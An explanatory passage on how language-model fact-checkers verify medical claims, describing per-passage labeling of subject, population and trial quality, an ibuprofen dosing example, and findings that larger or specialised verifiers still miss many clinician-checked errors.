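A predictor could assess several properties of a passage separately. Huang and colleagues had a language model label whether each passage concerned the right subject, covered the right group of patients, rested on a trustworthy trial with enough participants, and directly affirmed or contradicted the claim. In one of their examples, a checker may have to compare a claim that adults can take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours with a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, that is 300 to 600 mg, so the passage fits the claim, but the checker has to calculate the range to see this.

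A system could assign such labels before the verdict and combine them with the passage's date, the publisher's reliability record, or a rating of how likely the query is to retrieve harmful pages. Labeling would require extra model calls for every passage, and the model that assigns the labels could make the same mistakes as the checker.

Huang and colleagues found that the failures persisted even when they used larger verifiers, more reasoning effort, models trained on medical text, or web results limited to authoritative sites. On a subset of answers that clinicians had checked twice, GPT-5.4 found 25.6% of the errors, while an older model with 24 billion parameters found 34.9%.
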